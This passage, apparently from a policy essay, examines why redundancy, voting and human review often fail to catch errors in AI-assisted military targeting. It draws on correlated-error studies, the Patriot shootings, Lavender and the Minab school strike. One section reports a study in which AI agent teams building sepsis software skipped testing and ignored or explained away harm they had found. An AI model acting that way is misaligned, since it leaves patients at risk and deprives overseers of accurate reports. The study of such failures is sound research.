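Requiring agreement also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two civilian examples. The Airbus A310 had two separate programs controlling its flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, since the crew could land without it. Swedish railways ran two programs for some of their signals and turned the lights red whenever the results differed. Holding fire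 is usually a safe default when attacking a parked lorry, but on a warship with a missile coming towards it, the crew could die if the system held fire because the ship's detectors disagreed.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, offer a way to judge a set of detectors before choosing a voting rule. They count the objects that at least one detector gets right and the objects that all of them get right. No voting rule can do better than the first figure, because it cannot recover an object that every detector missed or misidentified, and none should do worse than the second. The wider the gap between the two figures, the more the choice of rule matters. If the gap is narrow, the detectors mostly succeed and fail together, so the extra ones add little. Nagao and Machida tried this on several detectors and cameras in a driving simulator.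 An army could apply it to existing test results, though the figures would hold only for conditions like those in the test.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and did not discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program that earlier work had checked thoroughly.

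Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 of the tests. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults affected more than one program. In one case, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them. More than one student remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. They had not copied this mistake from anyone or found it in the specification. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places.

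The experiment used short programs and a single problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming objected, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers concluded that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low, because joint failures would be too rare to measure.

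### How often AI models make the same mistake

Developers train AI models on overlapping data with similar methods, so one might expect them to share more mistakes than 27 students. Running one model several times adds little redundancy. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models that interpret images could follow paths and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Such matches would almost never happen by chance, because so many sequences are possible.

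Using different models helps less than one would hope, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. This agreement was more common between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but also benefit less from being combined.

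*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, which makes voting useful to a buyer who can't tell which model is best, so the study's conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. But 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed most of the potential benefit.

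Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for correlated voters, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. A headquarters that asks three models to predict an enemy's next move therefore gets little more than one independent opinion.

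For target detectors, how often they are wrong together is a better measure than how often they give identical wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers were wrong together. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. No method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by vote or by sending each question to the most suitable model, could have scored above 94.8%.

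Chen also tried to predict the 5.2% from how often pairs of models failed together, and got only 2.3%. A supplier who reports that any two of its detectors rarely fail together may therefore understate the risk that all of them will. Testers need to count how often all the detectors fail at once. The 5.2% estimate rests on just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

Choosing models for their differences reduces errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models construct their answers by checking how well a file-compression program could shrink pairs of answers together. Under majority vote, groups of five chosen for diversity on this measure gave about one-tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This gain is worth having because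 it takes little effort, but it is far smaller than the reduction in error rate from 10% to 0.9% that five independent voters would achieve.

Nearly all this evidence comes from exam questions and puzzles, and none of it from military images. Detectors might do better if they are trained on data from different sensors, or worse if they are trained on the same few examples of enemy vehicles. Still, the studies show that a developer who claims that detectors' errors are independent should have to demonstrate it.

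Voting can reduce error only if there is a right answer, which is a further problem when the vote is about what to do. In the nuclear decision benchmark described earlier, a model gave its usual answer to a prompt about 85% of the time, on a simplifying assumption. Taking the majority of five independent runs would raise that to about 97%. An officer would get more consistent advice, but if the model usually recommends escalation, voting would only make it do so more consistently. Similarly, when experts disagree about how many civilian deaths an attack can justify, winning a vote does not make the majority right. The redundancy reply therefore partly answers the data premise but barely addresses the judgment premise.

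### Why different sensors help more

Different kinds of sensors help because fewer things can make them all fail at once. Two programs that use the same camera share its lens, viewing angle and light, so if sea spray covers the lens, neither can detect the ship. Radar uses reflected radio waves and an infrared camera uses heat, so fog, darkness or paint that defeats an ordinary camera may have little effect on at least one of them.

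Suppose, with invented figures, that a plywood decoy fools a camera-based detector 90% of the time. A second detector that uses the same camera and was trained on similar pictures might be fooled in 90% of those cases, so the decoy would fool both 81% of the time. An infrared detector might be fooled in only 20% of them, because the decoy has no warm engine, which would reduce the joint failure rate to 18%. The infrared detector need not be more accurate overall than the second camera-based one, as long as it fails for different reasons.

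Requiring all the sensors to agree can make the system miss real targets. A real launcher that has stood with its engine off all night is cold too, so the infrared detector may reject it. Different sensors can also fail together if they feed the same software, rely on the same navigation signal or compare their readings with the same target list. Even when three sensors agree that a building stands at certain coordinates, their readings may reveal nothing about who uses it.

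People may complement software for the same reason. *LAION-C* (2025) compared which images humans and vision models misclassified, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical patterns. The scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. A human analyst with the same picture is therefore likely to make some different mistakes, provided that the analyst actually examines it.

### An enemy who searches for a shared weakness

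Nobody was trying to make the vacuum tubes in von Neumann's machine fail together, but an enemy designs deceptions to give military systems a shared cause of failure. A net that hides a launcher from one camera usually hides it from the next, and an inflatable decoy presents the same false shape to every program that examines it.

As with a single detector, the enemy needs only one camouflage pattern that works and can then paint it on every launcher. Suppose each of three programs fails on 10% of possible patterns, with 30% of those failures shared, so that a majority vote fails on 4.4% of patterns. An enemy who can test patterns will need about 23 attempts on average to find one that works, compared with about ten against a single program and about 36 against three independent ones. Redundancy delays the enemy, and the delay is longer if the enemy cannot capture a detector or see which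 launchers survive.

Some deceptions also leave no obvious sign of failure. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested printed patches designed to mislead vision software. On images like those the patches were made for, one vision-language model mostly failed by not finding the object, which a later component can detect. On street scenes the patches had not been designed for, the attacks succeeded less often, in about 35% of cases instead of 58%. But in most of these failures, the model misplaced or misidentified the object, and a component that receives only this output cannot detect the error. The conventional detectors still failed mainly by missing objects. That difference gives some reason to combine the two types, since one may reveal an error that is not apparent from the other's output.

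### Guards who rely on one another

Adding people can change how the others behave. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan, argued that this might make the sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three reasons. An extra guard might be an insider who lets the thieves in, which defeats the other guards as well (common-mode error). Each guard might also make less effort because others are watching (social shirking), and managers who feel well protected might take greater risks (overcompensation).

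Shirking can make two guards less effective than one. If one guard notices 80% of intruders, two who work independently and just as hard will notice 96%. But if each relaxes and notices only half, the pair will notice 75%. The pair does worse than one careful guard whenever each guard's rate falls below about 55%.

Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simple security system supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation depends on its author's assumptions about guards, so it is better evidence that the argument is coherent than of how real guards behave. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards differ from technical components, which do not affect one another's performance, and thought the problem arose wherever managers assign people to safety-critical tasks.

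AI agents can behave in a similar way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were asked to make it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The software could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

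With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone, or in one kind of team, was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave in a different kind of team.

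The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software and discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it removed 84% of single agents' advantage. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

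The comparison with Sagan's guards is inexact because they all do the same job, while these agents each wrote a different part. The closest match is the teams in which agents also checked one another's work. Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning a reviewer to each programmer, having programmers review each other, and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did a group chat.

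The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. A team of AI agents that divides a strike plan into intelligence, weapons and timing could do the same. All the models in the study came from Anthropic and none of the tasks was military, so the size of the benefit for military work is unknown. Because the safety lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team, it would probably miss any fault that model always misses, though it could correct faults the others had noticed and left alone.

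## What error correction needs in order to work

Correcting an error requires a sign that something is wrong, a source of truth that does not depend on the first output, time to consult that source, and an action that people can still stop or reverse. A bank that pays a forged cheque usually has all four, because the customer complains, the real signature is on file, a few days' delay does little harm, and the bank can return the money. An army that is about to bomb the wrong building may have none of them. Someone also has to act on the sign. Some of the agents in the sepsis experiment found that their team's software was missing patients and did nothing about it, and nobody acted on the warnings before the strike on the school in Minab.

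### Check bits

Engineers add extra bits to digital messages so that the receiver can detect errors. In a code that Richard Hamming published in 1950, the sender adds three check bits to every four bits of data. The sender chooses each check bit so that a particular group of four positions contains an even number of ones. For example, 1011 becomes 0110011. If noise flips the fifth bit, the receiver gets 0110111 and counts the ones in each group. The counts are odd for positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 and for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7, but even for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7. No other single flip would produce that pattern, so the receiver flips the fifth bit back.

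If noise flips each bit 1% of the time, independently, four unprotected bits arrive damaged in 3.9% of messages. With the check bits, the receiver ends up with a wrong message only 0.2% of the time. (Two flipped bits defeat the code, and the receiver then "corrects" a bit that was right.)

The code works because only 16 of the 128 possible seven-bit strings are valid, and flipping one bit of a valid string always produces an invalid one. But a wrong targeting recommendation can look just like a correct one, as when a list gives a clinic's coordinates as those of a headquarters. Error correction also requires the sender to start with the right message. If whoever wrote the target list was mistaken, check bits would only preserve the mistake in transmission.

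### A thousand recommendations

Suppose a decision support system recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer with independent evidence, such as fresh drone video, might catch 80% of the wrong ones, leaving 20. A reviewer who sees only the records the software used might catch 20%, leaving 80. That reviewer can spot a slip, such as confusing two people with the same name, but if the records are false, a wrong recommendation will appear correct.

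Reviewers also reject sound recommendations. If both reviewers turn down 5% of the 900 sound ones, each costs the army 45 good targets. The list from the reviewer with independent evidence is then 2.3% wrong, and the other list is 8.6% wrong. In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones the reviewer catches and *r* the share of sound ones the reviewer rejects, the share still wrong after review is

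*e*(1 − *c*) / (*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)).

When *c* equals *r*, this is *e*. Someone who crosses out a fifth of the list at random also catches 20% of the errors, but loses 180 sound targets, and 10% of the remaining list is still wrong. The share of errors that reviewers catch therefore means little without the share of sound recommendations they reject.

The consequences of a rejection also vary. Rejecting a parked lorry may cause only a delay, because an army can often look at it again tomorrow. Rejecting a correct warning of an incoming missile can lead to deaths.

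### Abstaining and watching the inputs

Armies can check a system's outputs in several ways, and none of them guarantees all four things that correction needs.

| Mechanism | Sign of an error | Independent truth | Time | Action can still be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining when unsure | Yes, if confidence is well calibrated | No | Almost none to abstain, more for whoever takes over | Yes, if doing nothing is safe |
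| Monitoring inputs | Only for unfamiliar inputs | No | Almost none to flag a case, more to examine it | Yes, if the monitor runs before the action |
| Human review | If the reviewer looks for one | Only with other evidence | Often minutes or more per case | Yes, before firing |
| Damage assessment | Sometimes | Often about damage, less often about who was there | Hours to weeks | Only for later strikes |

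A system that abstains passes a case to a person, instead of answering, when its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 answers, 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 60% confidence, and these percentages match how often it is right. It makes 120 errors, 40 in the first group and 80 in the second. If it abstains below 80% confidence, it answers only the first 800 cases, with 40 errors, and passes the other 200 to a person.

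This fails under distribution shift. With the same threshold, an overconfident detector like the Air Force's would let through nearly all of 1,000 answers, and about 750 of those would be wrong.

Engineers can instead monitor the inputs. One method records the patterns that training images produce inside the network and flags any new image whose pattern lies far from all of them, which can happen even when the network's confidence is high. But a flag shows only that the image is unusual, and the network's answer may still be right. The method also misses errors on images that look familiar, such as a school that still looks like the barracks it used to be, or a good decoy.

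A monitor also creates the most work during a war, when analysts have the least time for it. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 95% of 1,000 images a day are familiar, analysts have about 93 flags to check. If a war reduces the familiar share to 40%, they have 560. A commander without enough analysts to check them must either stop using the detector for flagged images or accept its answers unchecked.

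Bellotti, an engineer at a defence software company, recommends a simpler kind of monitoring in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together* (2021). A unit would set an "error budget", the number of errors it can tolerate in a given period before they endanger the mission. A sudden rise in errors could be a sign of a shift that isn't visible in any single image, but only if someone finds out which answers were wrong.

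### What reviewers do with wrong advice

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Experiments suggest that how well human approval works depends a lot on what the person can check.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had almost nothing to check a robot's advice against. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. After they answered, a robot gave a random opinion,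 and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answers 58% of the time when the robot disagreed with them, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In an online experiment with 423 people, they reversed their answers 67% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. A machine that showed its answer only as text changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid did.

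The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but they never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that it was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real target identification, but it does show how readily people defer to a machine when they have only an uncertain memory to rely on.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task with more evidence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features such as its wing and tail shape. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16%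 for those with the most. These rates include changes from wrong to right, so they measure the adviser's influence and not how many errors people accepted.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in the earlier study. On pictures clear enough to check, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 18% for the public. These figures adjust for scores in practice rounds and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

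The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues consider this well-placed trust. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the description did not indicate its accuracy. It makes sense for a soldier to trust a tested system more only if the tests covered the conditions of use.

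Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure apparently includes trials in which people already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change, so it is a poor estimate of how often reviewers would reject sound recommendations.

A study of trained personnel gives a better estimate. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 active-duty service members searched sonar images of the sea floor for dangerous objects. Software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. Across three sessions, they accepted 21% to 27% of the incorrect circles and rejected 17% to 22% of the correct ones. If reviewers of the thousand recommendations made errors at the same rates, they would leave in 21 to 27 wrong targets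 and reject roughly 160 to 200 correct ones.

The software did not noticeably help these operators, who found 79.4% of the main targets with it and 78.7% without it. Smith and colleagues also kept the operators awake for about 24 hours. The operators' accuracy held up, but their confidence became a slightly worse guide to whether a detection was correct. When they were rested, a correct detection had about a 75% chance of getting a higher confidence rating than a false one. By the next morning, the chance was 70%. A tired operator's confidence therefore deserves a little less weight, even if the operator is still finding as many targets.

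### Reviewers who make the machine worse

Adding a human reviewer can lower accuracy if the machine is better than the person. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants were right 65% of the time alone and 79% of the time after seeing a simulated face-recognition system's answer. The researchers had told them, correctly, that the system was right 92% of the time, so participants would have done better by always agreeing with it.

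The participants overruled correct answers but also missed many of the system's mistakes. On the pairs of faces the system got wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy by about 45% after two or five seconds of viewing and by 31% after ten. The difference could be due to chance, since the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time. Hua and colleagues did find that people changed their answers more often when they had less time to look.

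Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a recommendation. That may help, but participants in these experiments on drones, aircraft and faces had already committed to an answer, and many still abandoned correct ones. A stronger measure is to keep the person's and the machine's judgments separate and combine them with a formula. Hua and colleagues cite research in which this worked better than people or machines alone.

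Warning people that an AI can be wrong seems to help only modestly. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells. On the images that the AI got wrong, people who had its help made errors 35% of the time without a warning and 32% of the time with one. People working without the AI made errors on only 4% of those images.

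A more accurate system can also make human reviewers less careful. Pfaff cites the argument that people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Suppose engineers cut the errors in the thousand recommendations from 100 to 50, but reviewers go from catching 80% of them to catching 50%. Then 25 wrong targets get through instead of 20.

Commanders can measure this by adding known errors to the list, as long as they remove any that reviewers miss before anyone acts on them. Airport security services test screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Bellotti reports that Google deliberately caused failures in its own services because engineers had come to assume the services would never fail.

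Reviewers also need to be able to recognize a correct answer. In interviews with Bellotti's company, intelligence personnel pointed out that senior analysts learn their trade through years of tedious junior work. If software takes over that work, the next generation of reviewers may lack the experience to overrule it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise the same worry and add that one recommendation may combine several steps of analysis, which makes it hard to verify under time pressure.

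On questions of values, a reviewer may have no correct answer to find. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which saving more soldiers meant sacrificing more civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48% changed their answers, at almost the same rate for robot and human advisers. When the same adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers did so again. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have reconsidered on their own. Still, reviewers this easily swayed would be a weak safeguard against bad advice.

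### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify objects that the radar detects and show them to the operators as icons. The system also sends aircraft a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. A Patriot wrongly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

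According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, the Tornado's transponder was faulty, and US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and believed it was firing in self-defence. The crew therefore had no signal that it was making a mistake. It also had only about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

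A missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, or some 4,500 for each of the nine missiles. If one transponder in a hundred had failed to reply, there would have been 45 friendly flights without a reply for every missile. A crew that relied only on the missing reply to identify a missile would have been right about 2% of the time. Most flights never came near a Patriot, and speed and direction also help to identify a missile, but a rule that treats a missing reply as a threat will make mistakes when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said that a system unable to tell an aircraft from a missile needs much more restrictive rules about when to fire.

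The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the shootings. According to SpaceNews, the board found in its summary that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors, which could have provided an independent check.

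More human control does not guarantee a better decision. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The crew lacked a trustworthy way to determine what the aircraft was in the time they had.

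The Patriot's identification problem was also known before the war. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. The army had the information it needed to correct the fault but had not used it.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that Israel had used software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that it had marked up to 37,000 people and that the army had approved its wide use after a check of several hundred names found it correct about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

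If the 90% figure held for all 37,000, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Confirming that a target is male would catch only the women among them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 names in five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, the same work would take 21 people an eight-hour day. The time available to review each target therefore depends partly on how many reviewers an army assigns and how many targets it wants.

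The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

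The public evidence cannot settle this because, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, people without privileged access can hardly determine what part such a system played in a particular attack. If analysts examined other evidence for each target, the process had the independent check that Abraham's sources described as missing. But a longer review would not remove errors that commanders had decided to tolerate. If they approve men who each have a 90% chance of being a fighter, about one in ten of those men will not be fighters, even if every reviewer does the job perfectly.

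### Learning after the strike

After a strike, analysts study drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages to assess the damage. This can provide independent evidence about the target that was missing beforehand. For example, a second explosion suggests that a building held ammunition. The finding comes too late for anyone already killed, but it can prevent later mistakes if someone uses it to correct the target list or retrain the software.

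Delay limits how many mistakes error correction can prevent. If an army carries out 100 strikes a day, one in ten hits a wrong target, and the army needs a week to discover the cause, it will make about 70 wrong strikes before it can start correcting the cause.

The assessment may also fail to establish whether the target was correctly identified. A picture of a collapsed roof confirms that the bomb hit the building but not that the building was a headquarters. Whether the men killed in a strike were fighters can also be disputed, as it was after the al-Baghdadi raid. If assessors assume that all of them were, the records will not show any who were wrongly identified as fighters.

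Damage assessment also covers only the places the army struck, so it can reveal mistaken strikes but not launchers the software overlooked, unless they later fire. To learn about missed targets, an army has to examine a sample of the places its software rejected.

### Where results are quick and visible

Correction works much better when people can see the result almost at once. Pfaff points out that soldiers can, at least in principle, check whether a machine has identified a vehicle correctly and retrain it if it has not. A drone pilot with a working video link often sees within seconds whether the drone hit a tank. The pilot can send another drone if it missed, and the recording becomes a new training example.

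Missile defence can also provide quick feedback, because radar shows whether the incoming missile is still flying. As with drones launched one at a time, the crew can hold back its second interceptor until it sees whether the first has hit. If each has a 70% chance of hitting, waiting uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of two. However, the crew must detect the missile early enough for a second shot.

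The fastest correction happens inside a guided weapon, with no person involved. A homing missile measures how far off course it is many times a second and adjusts its steering. If each adjustment halves the error, ten of them reduce a 100-metre miss to about ten centimetres. The missile has everything correction requires, because each measurement shows the error, the sensor supplies new information, there is time for another adjustment and the missile can still turn. It can therefore hit reliably even when its first aim is poor.

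But this loop corrects only the weapon's course, not the choice of target. A drone that has locked on to a bus will correct its path towards the bus just as accurately as it would towards a tank. A pilot watching the video could notice the mistake and break off the attack, but if jamming has cut the link, automatic steering will carry the drone to the bus.

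## The Minab school strike: how the data and the checks failed

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, apparently because American officers had aimed them there. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the explanation that the missiles had been meant for the naval base next door. An American database still listed the school as part of that base.

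### From naval base to school

The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy compound. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found a football pitch and playground markings in an image from 2018. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

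The American record of the site stayed the same. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that the official target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* offers the plausible guess that the whole base had a single entry, with one of several aim points on what later became the school, and that nobody split the entry when Iran divided the base.

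In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. Others reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry in the database.

The Decoder also reports that the planners' satellite imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the pitch and playground markings were already there, so its age can't fully explain the mistake. Someone would still have needed to look for signs of a school, or compare the image with one from before the fence was built.

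The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, data that labelled the building a military target. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the missiles, which struck while classes were in progress. When DIA's data are old, officers are supposed to check them against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times in March that they did not yet know why nobody had caught the error.

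Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. Early in March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and Iranian officials gave at least 175. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the UN mission also counted at least 156.

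The prosecutor's figure is probably the best available, because it counts the dead by group and Iranian officials had no obvious reason to lower their earlier numbers. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of victims' names and matched some of the names to those on body bags and caskets.

### Maven and the pace of the campaign

The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month, an average of about 430 a day, which is less than half the first day's count. The Maven Smart System supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), which cites Reuters.

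Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the software has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack. According to Torpey, planners entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Work on target lists, which had once taken hours, took minutes.

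Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, selected in advance, and probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Planners therefore had years to check the target, and Washington chose when to start the war. But after years of neglect, many records needed checking at once, and Bloomberg's sources said the demand for an overwhelming opening attack left less time for confirmation.

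In March, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding. By then the military was using it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The investigators of the Minab strike did not submit their findings until April.

### What part AI played

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they thought was a common kind of human error. The newspaper cited an example from 1999, long before Maven, when the CIA relied partly on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens.

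Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, also blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information and even an internet search could have revealed the school. That is possible, but nobody has tested it. Maven's image recognition was right only about 60% of the time in the 2024 figures that Air Force Times cites, although a football pitch in a clear picture should be easier to recognise than a tank in snow.

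CNN's sources said the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts for users to re-verify outdated intelligence, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two sources told Cohen that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike.

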